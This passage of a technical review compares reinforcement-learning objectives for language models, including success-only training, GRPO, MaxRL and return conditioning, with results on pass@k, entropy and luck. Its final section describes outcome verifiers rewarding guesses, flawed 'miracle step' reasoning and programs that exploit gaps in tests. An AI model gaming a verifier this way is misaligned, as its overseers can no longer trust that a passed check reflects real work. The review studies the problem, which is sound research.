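| AIME 2025, 16 | 22.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 28.4 | 26.6 |
| AIME 2025, 256 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
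| AMC23, 1 | 41.0 | 62.6 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.0 |
| AMC23, 16 | 85.1 | 80.3 | 87.6 | 85.1 | 85.3 |
| AMC23, 256 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 |

The success-only model had the best pass@1 on both competition sets, but its advantage over the untrained model disappeared quickly as the number of tries, k, grew. On MATH it was ahead with two tries and behind with four. It fell behind between four and eight tries on AMC23, and between eight and sixteen on AIME. The failure-only model matched or beat the untrained model at every k, although it never trained on a correct answer.

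At k = 256, differences on the small tests could be due to chance. On AIME 2025, for example, the success-only model's deficit is one problem out of 30. Its 5.7-point deficit on MATH is much harder to attribute to chance.

Entropy on the test problems followed the same order. It dropped rapidly under success-only training, fell more slowly under GRPO and PPO, and stayed close to the untrained model's level under failure-only training. The success-only model also got all eight answers right on the largest share of training prompts. Its greedy accuracy rose quickly at first, then levelled off, and the other methods overtook it.

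A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without reasoning at length first. Zhu and colleagues switched this "thinking" mode off for training and testing, so they knew the model had abilities it was not using. On the MATH test, failure-only training reached a pass@1 of 94.0 and GRPO reached 93.9, close to the 94.5 that the untrained model scores with thinking switched on. Success-only training did not improve the model, and it substantially lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. It reinforced the weaker style of answer that the model already tended to produce with thinking switched off.

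Performance declined noticeably when models were trained for hundreds of steps only on penalties for wrong answers. Training on both correct and wrong answers, but giving correct ones a tenth of the weight, avoided the decline and achieved a pass@1 of 76.6 and a pass@256 of 96.7 on MATH. All of these tests used Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics before any reinforcement learning.

### Where a penalty sends the probability

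A penalty can improve a model only if the probability it removes moves to better options. In the toy policy with one adjustable score per option, a reward raises the chosen option's score and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities, and a penalty does the reverse. The table shows one update of each kind for the sum 47 + 38, with a step size of 1.

| Option | Before | After rewarding one column addition | After penalising one forgotten carry |
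|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the columns correctly | 30.0% | 55.7% | 43.3% |
| Rounds, then subtracts correctly | 15.0% | 11.9% | 18.6% |
| Forgets the carry | 50.0% | 28.0% | 32.4% |
| Makes another error | 5.0% | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Total for correct answers | 45.0% | 67.6% | 61.9% |

The reward raises the total success rate more than the penalty does, but it makes rounding, the second correct method, less likely. The penalty makes both correct methods more likely, and also the remaining error. It still favours column addition, the likelier correct method, as the odds of column addition over rounding rise from 2 to about 2.3, compared with about 4.7 after the reward.

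Zhu and colleagues also note that the penalty's effect on a token's score shrinks as the token becomes nearly certain, so penalising a wrong answer written in good English does little damage to the model's English. The penalty also stops once the model stops making mistakes, which avoids drift on problems it has mastered. They contrast this with an entropy bonus, a common addition to the objective that rewards spread-out choices. The bonus lowers the scores of tokens merely because they are likely, and it can raise the scores of implausible ones.

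The probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. On fresh attempts, the success-only and failure-only rules therefore have exactly the same expected gradient. In the toy policy, both rules raise the score of column addition relative to rounding by an average of 0.0825 per attempt.

The rules differ in how far single samples stray from that average. The chance that two random correct answers use different methods starts at 44.4 percent. After one attempt and its update, it averages 40.3 percent under the success-only rule and 43.1 percent under the failure-only rule. Smaller steps and larger batches shrink this gap, so sampling noise is probably not the whole explanation in a real model.

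Two details of the experiment could add to the difference, though it is unclear how much each contributed. First, Zhu and colleagues made more than one update per batch, so some updates used answers from an earlier version of the model, and old successes and old failures do not have equivalent effects. Second, their loss divides each answer's update by its length, which makes the two expected gradients unequal and favours short answers more in success-only training than in failure-only training.

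Whether penalising failures helps also depends on whether a correct answer is among the model's likely alternatives. This is true of Qwen models on MATH, but the small Qwen models that Samineni and colleagues trained only on failures scored zero on Countdown.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* adds a reason for the late decline. Its experiments used 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models trained on 25,000 competitive programming problems. Runs that gave failures extra weight kept their entropy high and learned quickly, but their rewards and pass@100 later fell. The change in the network's output layer had become almost one-dimensional, with nearly all of it along one fixed pattern.

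Failures are varied, so their updates mostly cancelled when summed. The part they had in common remained, and it suppressed tokens that do not belong in code. Correct programs are more alike, so the sum kept more of their detail. High entropy therefore did not guarantee that the model was still learning new ways to solve problems.

### Narrowing when failures count too

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues raised a broader doubt about reinforcement learning with a verifier. As Zhu and colleagues summarise it, this training mainly shifts a model towards rewarded answers it could already produce, without giving it new reasoning abilities. The evidence is that trained models do better than the same models before this training when given few tries, but can do worse when given many. These training methods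 include GRPO, which penalises failures.

Later experiments often show the same pattern. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three models with GRPO on GSM8K and tested them on several tasks. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the model scored lower on both pass@16 and pass@32 after GRPO than before it. Pass@64 also fell slightly on Chaudhry's counting task under both GRPO and RFT.

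Ba and colleagues compared GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that randomly alters copies of the model's parameters, scores each copy, and moves the model towards the copies that scored well. With matched computation, evolution strategies raised average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32 above the untrained model's, though GRPO raised pass@1 more. Evolution strategies never directly reinforce individual sampled answers, which may be why the model kept more of its alternative answers.

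Trained models do not always fall below the untrained model. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCo*, trained three models on MATH and averaged pass@64 over five mathematics tests. ReCo is their modified version of GRPO.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.5 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.4 | 69.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.7 | 46.2 | 57.5 |

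On average, GRPO left both Qwen models slightly above their starting points and badly damaged the Llama model, but results varied by test. GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@64 from 34.7 to 39.9 on AIME 2025, but lowered it from 94.1 to 92.8 on the easier MATH problems. Zhu and colleagues' results for the same model follow the same pattern.

So Yue and colleagues' finding describes a common tendency, but the experiments do not show that it is a limit on what reinforcement learning can do. Even where a trained model falls behind at a large k, the comparison is hard to interpret. A verifier that checks only the final answer also accepts lucky guesses, and a model with hundreds of tries has more chances to guess correctly.

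The toy policy shows why using failures does not prevent narrowing. Column addition is twice as likely as rounding, so it appears twice as often among the successes. Its score rises by an average of 0.165 per attempt, against 0.0825 for rounding. A baseline doesn't change these figures, because they are the exact expected gradients. Exact success conditioning would preserve the odds between the two methods, but an ordinary gradient step on the scores raises the score of the more common method by more.

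Park and colleagues identify this repeated reinforcement of common answers as one cause of GRPO's narrowing. ReCo counteracts it by dividing each answer's weight by an estimate of how often the model would produce that answer. The true probability of a long answer is tiny and depends heavily on its length, so they use the geometric mean of its token probabilities instead. An answer with a mean of 0.6 gets 1.5 times the weight of an answer with a mean of 0.9.

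ReCo also changes the updates to individual tokens. GRPO multiplies a token's update by the ratio of its current probability to its old one, so a token that has already gained probability gets a larger update. ReCo instead uses the ratio of the current p(1 − p) to the old one, where p is the token's probability. This ratio becomes small once the choice of token is nearly certain. On the smallest model, average pass@64 was 65.8 with GRPO, 68.1 when only the answer weights were corrected, 67.7 when only the token weights were corrected, and 68.9 with both corrections.

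Park and colleagues compared the first 300 characters of 16 answers to each prompt to see whether the model started its solutions differently. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, nearly all the openings were distinct at the start of training. After 580 steps, the share of distinct openings had dropped to 66 percent under GRPO but was still 95 percent under ReCo.

Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GRPODropout*, go further and delete some correct answers from the batch. Their analysis estimates how much each answer's update changes the entropy:

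h = (A / G) × (s − H),

where A is the answer's advantage, G is the number of answers in the group, s is the answer's surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability) and H is the entropy, which is the average surprisal. Rewarding a likely answer lowers entropy, and so does penalising an unlikely one, because most of the probability it loses goes to answers that were already likely. Rewarding an unlikely answer or penalising a likely one raises entropy.

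GRPODropout marks answers for removal, starting with those that reduce entropy most, until it estimates that the rest will no longer lower entropy overall. It then puts the marked wrong answers back, so it removes only correct answers that the model was already likely to give. Suppose a group has four correct answers, each with a GRPO advantage of +1, and four wrong ones, each with an advantage of −1. If the method removes two correct answers, the remaining advantages sum to −2, and penalties would dominate the update. The method therefore subtracts a new average, weighted by the answers' probabilities, from the remaining advantages.

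Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on mathematics. Their method had higher average accuracy than GRPO over ten benchmarks, with 55.0 percent against 54.1 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 65.9 against 63.0 for the 4-billion model and 67.3 against 66.3 for the 8-billion model. On the 4-billion model, it used an average of 7.03 of every eight answers, excluding groups in which all answers received the same reward. Average pass@32 on four competition sets was 75.2 percent, compared with 63.5 for GRPO, though another entropy-preserving method in the comparison reached 76.9.

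Recentring the advantages was essential, because without it average accuracy fell to 28.8 percent on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 16.0 percent on the 4-billion-parameter model. Deleting only unlikely wrong answers, with recentring, also kept entropy high on the larger model and gave 65.3 percent accuracy. Penalties can therefore also reduce variety, depending on which failures are penalised.

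### The case of MaxRL

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* provides the strongest evidence against the idea that ignoring failures reduces exploration. Its method, MaxRL, averages over each task's successes, which gives hard tasks more weight. In the paper's experiments, MaxRL preserved pass@k much better than GRPO.

In the largest test, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 answers per prompt. They were then evaluated on AIME 2025, BeyondAIME, MATH-500 and Minerva. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, MaxRL had a higher pass@k at large k than both GRPO and the untrained model. Its pass@1 was similar to GRPO's or better. With a perfect verifier to select correct answers, GRPO needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times as many samples to match MaxRL.

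A smaller test used mazes so that the model never had to repeat a training problem. The model had about 3 million parameters and trained on one million mazes, after a short period of imitation to give it some initial success. The test compared MaxRL with GRPO and RLOO. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward, without further scaling. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat RLOO with 128 at every k tested, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. For models trained with RLOO or GRPO, pass@k was almost the same as pass@1, so extra tries hardly helped.

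The opposite case is a small dataset that the model sees many times, as when a 360-million-parameter language model was trained on GSM8K for up to 50 passes. RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes, and their pass@k then deteriorated severely. MaxRL learned more slowly but overtook them after about 30 passes, and it kept its pass@k above the untrained model's for much of the run.

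These results show that a method built on averaging successes need not narrow a model more than GRPO does. They do not support discarding failures, because the practical version of MaxRL subtracts the mean reward and so learns from failures, as RLOO and GRPO do. On any one prompt, all three methods weight successes against failures in the same proportion. They differ in how much weight they give each task, so the comparison measures the effect of task weighting.

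*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that GRPO's extra weight on tasks the model nearly always solves may contribute to the loss of pass@k. That can only be part of the explanation, because RLOO gives each task's success rate equal weight and its pass@k also deteriorated on GSM8K. Both methods lack MaxRL's strong emphasis on tasks the model seldom solves.

### Separating the two causes

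Zhu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of discarding failures. Apart from the division by length, their success-only and failure-only objectives give each task the same weight. On MATH, the success-only model lost 5.7 points of pass@256 and the failure-only model lost none. GRPO, which trains on both successes and failures, lost 1.4 points, so about three-quarters of the success-only model's loss was in excess of GRPO's. This comparison is rough because GRPO also weights tasks differently and, unlike the success-only run, included a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

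*Don't Let Gains FADE* reports a complementary test, which keeps GRPO's treatment of successes (without the division by the standard deviation) and divides the weight of failures by a factor δ. When δ was above 1, so that failures counted for less, entropy collapsed faster. This change also alters the weight of each task, since successes and failures on the same task push in the same direction on average. On fresh attempts, the weight on ∇p becomes

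(1 − p) + p/δ.

At δ = 2, a task with a 10 percent success rate has a weight of 0.95, and one with a 90 percent success rate has a weight of 0.55. Downweighting failures therefore shifted emphasis towards hard tasks. Entropy still fell faster, so too much emphasis on easy tasks cannot be the reason.

The same experiments varied the emphasis on hard tasks while keeping successes and failures in balance. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a weight of 1 − p improved pass@k by about 5 percent over GRPO. The best results came from concentrating on tasks with success rates between 30 and 50 percent. Shifting the emphasis further towards the hardest tasks left fewer usable examples and made updates noisier, particularly once the model had learned most of what it could solve. According to the analysis, tasks of medium difficulty were best for the 32-billion-parameter model. MaxRL's steeper weighting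 may therefore not be the best choice for every model.

Entropy collapsed when the researchers removed the adjustment for failures from their combined method, whereas pass@10 and pass@100 fell when they removed the emphasis on hard tasks. Discarding failures thus seems to be the main reason that a success-only policy becomes more certain of its most likely answers, while weak emphasis on hard tasks seems to be a major reason that it stops finding solutions that it used to find occasionally. But discarding failures also lowered pass@k in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, so the effects of the two causes are not fully separate.

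Rejection-sampling fine-tuning that pools successes across tasks has both weaknesses. Averaging the successes within each task would correct the weighting without using failures. Comparing that version with practical MaxRL, on the same tasks and with the same number of attempts, would show how much of MaxRL's pass@k depends on its use of failures.

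## When does a success reflect luck and not good choices?

When chance affects the outcome of a task, training only on successes can favour risky actions over reliable ones. The training set includes a risky action only when the attempt succeeded, so a policy can learn to take the same risk without being able to reproduce the luck. Whether training favours risky actions depends mainly on what counts as a success and on which attempts supply the data.

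### Copying the actions without the luck

Suppose a robot opens a drawer to fetch a tool. Half the time the tool is at the front, where a single grab by the old policy succeeds 90 percent of the time. Otherwise it has slid to the back, where a grab succeeds 10 percent of the time. The tool is at the front in 90 percent of the successful attempts, but a new policy trained on those attempts will still find it at the back half the time.

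A situation's frequency among successful attempts is its ordinary frequency multiplied by V(s)/p, where V(s) is the chance of success from that situation and p is the overall success rate. For a tool at the back, this factor is 0.1/0.5, so the situation is one-fifth as common in the training data as in use.

This mismatch affects a real network, because training puts little weight on mistakes in situations that the data seldom contain, but it does not affect the exact success-conditioned policy, whose formula applies to each situation separately. Russo's error bound accounts for the mismatch with a factor M, which is the largest value, over all situations, of how often the exact success-conditioned policy meets a situation divided by how often that situation occurs in the old policy's successes. (Russo's main text inverts this ratio, but the proof requires it this way round.) The limit on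 the difference in success rates becomes √(MΔ/2), where Δ is again the trained policy's excess log loss. For the robot, M is 5, so an excess of 0.02 allows a difference of up to 22 percentage points instead of 10.

The gap disappears when actions have deterministic consequences. The probability of a particular sequence among the successes is the product of the success-conditioned policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses given success. Luck comes from the environment's responses. In text generation, adding a token has only one possible result, so every response has probability 1 and M is 1. A lucky guess in a text is a choice of tokens, so training can copy it.

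This holds for one prompt at a time. If the learner pools the successes from the easy and hard sums used earlier, the hard sum makes up half of the tasks but only an eighth of the examples, so M is 4. Chance also affects outcomes when a language model deals with something it can't predict. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) lists holding a conversation and driving a car among realistic tasks with random outcomes.

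### A safe action and a gamble

When rewards vary by degree, someone has to decide which attempts count as successes. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.6, and a gamble gives 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. The old policy chooses each half the time, so its average reward is 0.45.

If only returns above 0.9 count as successes, every success comes from the gamble. Exact success conditioning therefore moves all the probability to the gamble. The success rate under this criterion doubles from 15 to 30 percent, but the average return falls to 0.30.

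Russo describes a labelling rule that preserves the original objective. The rule scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then randomly labels each attempt a success with probability equal to its return. The success rate then equals the average return, so improving one improves the other. The safe action succeeds 60 percent of the time and the gamble 30 percent, which gives the safe action two-thirds of the successes.

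| What counts as a success | Probability of the safe action after one exact round | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.45 |
| Return above 0.9 | 0% | 0.30 |
| Random label, in proportion to the return | 67% | 0.50 |
| Return above 0.5 | 77% | 0.53 |

A threshold of 0.5 does better than the random labels, because it separates the two actions more sharply. The safe action always passes and the gamble passes 30 percent of the time. Russo's formula covers both the help and the harm:

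gain with the threshold / gain with random labels = √(Ĩ/I) × correlation.

Here I is the action-influence under the random labels and Ĩ is the same quantity under the threshold, so their square roots measure how much the chance of success varies between actions, relative to its average. The correlation is between the actions' advantages under the true reward and those under the threshold. For a single decision, the gain is the exact change in average return. In longer tasks, it is the improvement from changing one decision and then continuing with the old policy.

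With random labels, √I is 0.15/0.45, or one-third, and the gain is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, √Ĩ is 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, and the correlation is 1, so the gain is 1.6 times as large. With a threshold of 0.9, √Ĩ rises to 1 but the correlation is −1, so the change is three times as large as with random labels, but in the wrong direction.

Russo illustrates the same trade-off with 100 slot-machine arms and a policy that initially chooses among them uniformly. One arm pays 0.9 on average, with little variation. The other 99 average 0.5, but their payouts cluster near 0 and 1. As the threshold rises, training at first improves the true average return by much more than the random labels would. Beyond some point, training makes the policy worse, because the volatile arms clear a very high threshold more often than the reliable one.

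We can estimate the size of the effect by treating all 99 volatile arms as typical, from the middle of Russo's range. Random labels raise the special arm's share of choices from 1 to 1.8 percent, and a threshold of 0.85 raises it to 3.1 percent. At a threshold of about 0.97, the special arm and a volatile one pass equally often. At 0.99, the special arm's share falls to about 0.2 percent. A user who doesn't know how the payouts vary can't tell in advance where the threshold becomes harmful.

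A learner can imitate every attempt with a weight equal to its return, instead of drawing random labels. This gives the same update on average, with less noise. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that repeating this update never lowers the expected return and eventually reaches the best possible policy. The proof requires positive rewards and exact updates, so it doesn't cover the sampling error that causes lock-in.

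The weights also have to be proportional to the return. Many methods use an exponential of the return instead, and Štrupl and colleagues show that this can change which policy is best, contrary to an earlier claim. In the example above, weighting each attempt by e raised to three times its return gives the safe action a weight of 6.05 and the gamble an average weight of 6.73, so training favours the gamble. Applying the exponential to each action's average return would avoid this, but the learner would first have to estimate those averages.

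### Asking for a high return

Return-conditioned policies, such as Decision Transformers, have the same problem when the operator asks for a high score. Paster and colleagues demonstrate it with three actions that the old policy chooses equally often. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time, but its losses the other half bring its average down to −2.5. The third also has random rewards with a negative average, but never gives exactly 1.

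Among the attempts that returned 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used the gamble, which has an average return of −2.5. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore takes that gamble a third of the time, and its average return is −0.17. More data doesn't help, because these proportions are already correct. Conditioning on a return of 1 does raise the chance of getting exactly 1 from 50 to 83 percent, but it ignores the size of the losses.

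Paster and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind reliably reaches a goal only if the goal is independent of luck in the environment. This means that, in the training data, knowing that an attempt reached the goal does not help to predict how the environment responded to the actions. A return of 1 does not meet this condition, because knowing the return reveals that the gamble won.

ESPER tries to remove the effect of luck by sorting attempts into groups. One network assigns the groups, and another uses them to predict the environment's next state. The first network is trained to make those predictions worse, so that a group carries information about the actions but not about the luck. ESPER then averages the returns within each group, including both wins and losses, and conditions the policy on that average. It needs the failures because successes alone are not enough to estimate how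 often a gamble loses.

On the three-action problem, ESPER reached the maximum return of 1, while a Decision Transformer's best average was −0.02. On a simplified version of the tile game 2048, ESPER won 81 percent of games and the Decision Transformer won 57 percent. Training the Decision Transformer on all five million steps in the dataset, instead of 5 percent of them, did not improve its play. ESPER depends on modelling the environment well, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings.

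Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, set out conditions under which asking for a return is safe. Let H be the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest probability that a step departs from its usual result, and let α be the smallest chance, from any starting point, that the old policy's return equals the target. If the operator also reduces the target by each reward received along the way, the average return falls short of the target by at most

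ε(1/α + 2)H².

If nothing is random, ε is zero and the policy achieves the target. The policy is then optimal if the operator asks for the best possible return and the data contain examples of it.

Even a little randomness can greatly reduce the average return when the target return is rare. In one example, with ε set to 0.01, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.99, and a gamble gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 1 percent. The old policy chooses each action half the time and earns 0.50 on average. Conditioning on a return of 1 makes the new policy always gamble, which lowers the average return to 0.01. The old policy reaches a return of 1 with a probability α of just 0.005, so the bound permits a shortfall of about 2, which is more than the entire reward.

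Another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues has no misleading target. A good action succeeds 99 percent of the time and a bad one 1 percent, but the old policy takes the good action only 1 percent of the time. Conditioning on success gives each action a probability of 50 percent. They count this as a failure, since the best policy would succeed 99 percent of the time. But the success rate has risen from 2 to 50 percent, and a second exact round with new attempts would raise it to 98 percent. They study learning from a fixed dataset, which doesn't allow new attempts.

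### Relabelled successes

Some methods learn from failed attempts by changing the goal afterwards. If a robot was told to reach the door but ended at the window, the learner treats the attempt as a successful example of reaching the window. Every attempt therefore counts as a success at something. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that this procedure can make a policy worse.

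The update has two steps. Pooling the relabelled attempts averages the policies for all the goals, because it ignores which goal the policy was pursuing when it acted. Conditioning on the outcome then raises the probability of actions that often lead to the desired goal. Conditioning always improves on the averaged policy, but averaging may reduce returns by more than conditioning can restore. In an illustration with two tasks, returns end up about 13 percent lower than before the update.

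The smallest example comes from *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022). An agent must reach goal A or goal B, each requested half the time, by pressing button A or button B. Each button leads to the goal with the same letter with probability 0.6 and otherwise to the other goal. The best policy is to press the button that matches the requested goal, which succeeds 60 percent of the time.

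Suppose training starts from that policy, which presses both buttons equally often overall. Of the attempts that ended at A, 60 percent used button A, and 40 percent used button B and reached A by chance. The new policy therefore presses the matching button 60 percent of the time, and its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent. Further rounds of training don't change this rate, because the pooled data still contain both buttons equally often. Starting from random button presses leads to the same 52 percent.

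If the learner had kept only the attempts that reached the requested goal, the best policy would have stayed the same. Eysenbach and colleagues show that exact updates guarantee improvement if the user cares about one outcome and collects new attempts aimed only at that outcome. For several goals, they propose dividing out the policy averaged across goals. Averaging is harmless if different goals involve different situations, and it can reduce noise if they require similar actions. It does the most harm when goals involve the same situations but require different actions.

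If the buttons always worked, every attempt that ended at A would have used button A, and relabelling would cause no error. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that the iterated method reaches optimal policies in deterministic environments. The paper also shows that the method stays close to optimal when the environment is close enough to deterministic. For unlimited rounds, it proves this closeness in two special cases, one of which is when there is only one optimal policy, and more generally for a version that mixes each new policy with random choice.

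Elsewhere, an arbitrarily small change to the environment can change the outcome abruptly. These results assume finite environments, unlimited data and no approximation by a network. They also measure success at reaching the requested goal, so they do not conflict with the example of the gamble that returns 1 once in a hundred tries. If the goal is a return of exactly 1, that gamble is the only way to reach it.

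### Why the guarantee still holds

Russo's proof that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate also covers random environments. An action's share of the successes depends on how often it succeeds across all the environment's possible responses. A gamble that wins 30 percent of the time gets credit only for those wins, so its failures reduce its share. Using the new policy for only the first decision therefore cannot lower the success rate. The same is true of using it for the first two decisions, and so on until it makes every decision.

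The guarantee applies only to the event the learner conditions on. With a threshold of 0.9, the chance of a return above 0.9 rises while the average return falls. Russo attributes the failures described by Paster and colleagues to this kind of mismatch between the success criterion and the user's objective, and the examples support that explanation.

It doesn't fully explain the relabelling failures. In the two-button example, success means reaching the requested goal, which is exactly what the user wants. The guarantee compares the new policy with the one that generated the pooled data, which presses buttons without regard to the request and succeeds 50 percent of the time. The new policy succeeds 52 percent of the time, which is better than 50 percent but worse than the 60 percent the agent achieved when it took the request into account.

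The guarantee also assumes unlimited data. If the learner tries the safe action and the gamble once each, with random labels, there is a 12 percent chance that only the gamble succeeds.

### Credit for useless and harmful steps

Luck also affects which steps get credit, because the learner imitates every step in a successful attempt, including the useless and harmful ones. Averaging over many attempts can correct some of this.

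Suppose half of all attempts include a detour that lowers the chance of success from 60 to 30 percent. One-third of the successes then contain the detour. Training on these makes the detour more probable, but the successes without it outweigh them, so exact success conditioning lowers its probability from 50 to 33 percent. Two more rounds lower it to 20 and then 11 percent.

A step that doesn't affect the chance of success is as common among successes as among all attempts, so training only on successes leaves its expected probability unchanged. Averaging over many successes keeps useless steps from spreading but doesn't remove them. A step that the old policy always takes also survives, however harmful it is, because every success includes it.

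The correction needs enough successes. With five, there is a 21 percent chance that most of them contain the harmful detour, and this falls to about 4 percent with 20. Detecting smaller effects takes far more data, as with Russo's two nearly equal arms.

More data does not help if the attempts come from policies of different quality. Suppose a strong policy succeeds 90 percent of the time and always begins with a useless step, while a weak one succeeds 10 percent of the time and never takes that step. If each supplies half the attempts, 90 percent of the successes begin with the useless step, and training makes it much more common. A buffer that stores attempts from many rounds can mix policies in this way. Russo notes that the policy being trained then needs the full history of the attempt as input. A network that sees it has taken the useless step can then continue as the strong policy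 would, whereas a network without the history copies the step and then a blend of both policies' later choices.

Selecting whole attempts also discards the good steps in failed ones. Penalising whole failures doesn't solve this, because it penalises their good steps too. Methods based on dynamic programming do better in principle, because they estimate each action's value from the value of the situation it leads to. They can then combine a good start from one attempt with a good finish from another.

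Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned training does not always find the best policy, even with unlimited data. They also give a deterministic task in which the better first action leads to a higher return only if the policy then keeps repeating an action that the data-collecting policy takes 10 percent of the time. If the task has H steps, return-conditioned training needs on the order of 10^(H/2) attempts to learn to prefer that first action, or about ten billion for 20 steps. Dynamic programming needs only data that cover the individual steps. Imitating just the highest-scoring attempts, the method closest to success-only training, has similar limits.

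In their experiments, how much judging whole attempts hurt performance depended on the reward. A simulated point had to reach a goal region, and the data came from random walks that drifted towards one corner. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, most walks that reached it had lost more reward in the ring than they gained, and return-conditioned policies never learned to earn a positive return. They did well when the reward rose gradually as the point approached the goal. On standard robot-control datasets, dynamic programming usually performed better, but return-conditioned methods beat a simple version of it on a dataset of only 25 human demonstrations, where their greater stability mattered more.

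## What is learned from a success reached the wrong way?

A verifier that checks only the outcome accepts a success however the policy reached it. The policy may have guessed the answer, written a program that exploits a gap in the tests, or followed a rule that works only on the training tasks. Imitating these attempts can make such behaviour more likely because the policy produces it itself, whereas it cannot copy luck in the environment.

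### Correct answers with faulty working

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) defines a false positive as a correct final answer reached by flawed reasoning. It argues that false positives limit self-improvement, because a model can seem to learn correct reasoning while learning faulty deductions.

False positives, meaning correct answers reached by flawed reasoning, are common in verified data. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used the language model Qwen3-32B to check three other models' working on mathematics problems, and found flaws in 20 to 40 percent of the correct answers. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), with Claude as the judge, reports 26.3 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *ContextRL* (2026), which trains models that read images as well as text, counts 20,600 false positives among about 230,000 answers. Its figures imply that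 false positives make up about 15 percent of the answers that a plain answer check would pass. All these rates depend on the judge. Ding and colleagues found that many smaller judges object to trivial faults, such as a fraction left unsimplified.

False positives, where a model reaches the correct answer through wrong reasoning, are more common on problems that the model seldom solves. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), a 62-billion-parameter model found a correct answer to 84.5 percent of the MATH problems within 256 tries. For problems where only one try gave the correct answer, a manual check put the false positive rate at 30 percent. The paper estimates that, without false positives, the model would still have solved more than 68 percent of the MATH problems within 256 tries.

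Some flaws matter more than others. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classified 131 flaws in correct answers by a four-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes alone. In 34 cases the model skipped a necessary check, such as whether a number it divided by could be zero. In 15 cases the error could not affect the result. For example, the model found −5 instead of 5, but the question asked for the absolute value. Another 21 were "miracle steps", in which the right answer appears abruptly after working that does not lead to it.

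Mang and colleagues suspect that the model often memorised these answers during its original training. They made it answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct one for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps and 63 percent of other false positives. Answers in one of the test sets, AIME 2024, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4 percent of the time. The model may also have used partial knowledge of the problem to narrow the range, so the test does not prove memorisation.

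To measure how correct answers with flawed reasoning affect training, Ding and colleagues gave them the same negative reward as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first but later did considerably better on AIME 2024. Flawed solutions therefore seem to help the model while it has few sound ones to learn from, and to hold it back afterwards. The experiment used a policy gradient method. Success-only training would drop the flawed answers without penalising them, which might have a weaker effect.

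### Guessing on a four-option question

Suppose a question has four options and the policy reasons soundly in a fraction k of its attempts, always reaching the right answer. In the rest, it guesses and is right one time in four. The share of guesses among the answers that pass is

((1 − k)/4) / (k + (1 − k)/4) = (1 − k)/(1 + 3k).

| Attempts with sound reasoning | Pass rate | Guesses among the answers kept |
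|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.5% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 20% |
| 10% | 32.5% | 69% |
| 1% | 25.8% | 96% |

On harder questions, a larger share of the correct answers are guesses, so the policy learns less from them about how to solve the question. Giving hard tasks more weight, as the logarithmic objective does, therefore also gives more weight to guesses. Guessing also keeps the pass rate at or above 25 percent, so a question that the policy can hardly ever solve looks only moderately hard.

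Longer answers make blind guessing much less effective, as the AIME figure shows. But a model that can rule out most possibilities is again choosing among a few.

### Does sound reasoning win anyway?

Outcome rewards can favour sound reasoning even when the reasoning isn't checked, because sound reasoning succeeds more often. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for GRPO. Let α be the probability that an attempt with sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the same for unsound reasoning. The proof assumes that α is greater than β, and that each group of answers is large and contains both successes and failures. The group's average reward then lies between α and β, so on average sound attempts have a positive advantage and unsound ones a negative advantage. Training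 therefore makes sound reasoning more probable.

The same argument applies to success-only training. By Bayes' rule, one exact round multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by α/β. This ratio is 4 in the guessing example, so if each round used new questions of the same kind, sound reasoning would rise from 10 percent of attempts to 31, 64 and then 88 percent over three rounds. Sound reasoning becomes more common even when 96 percent of the kept answers are guesses, because in that case it made up 1 percent of the attempts but 4 percent of the successes.

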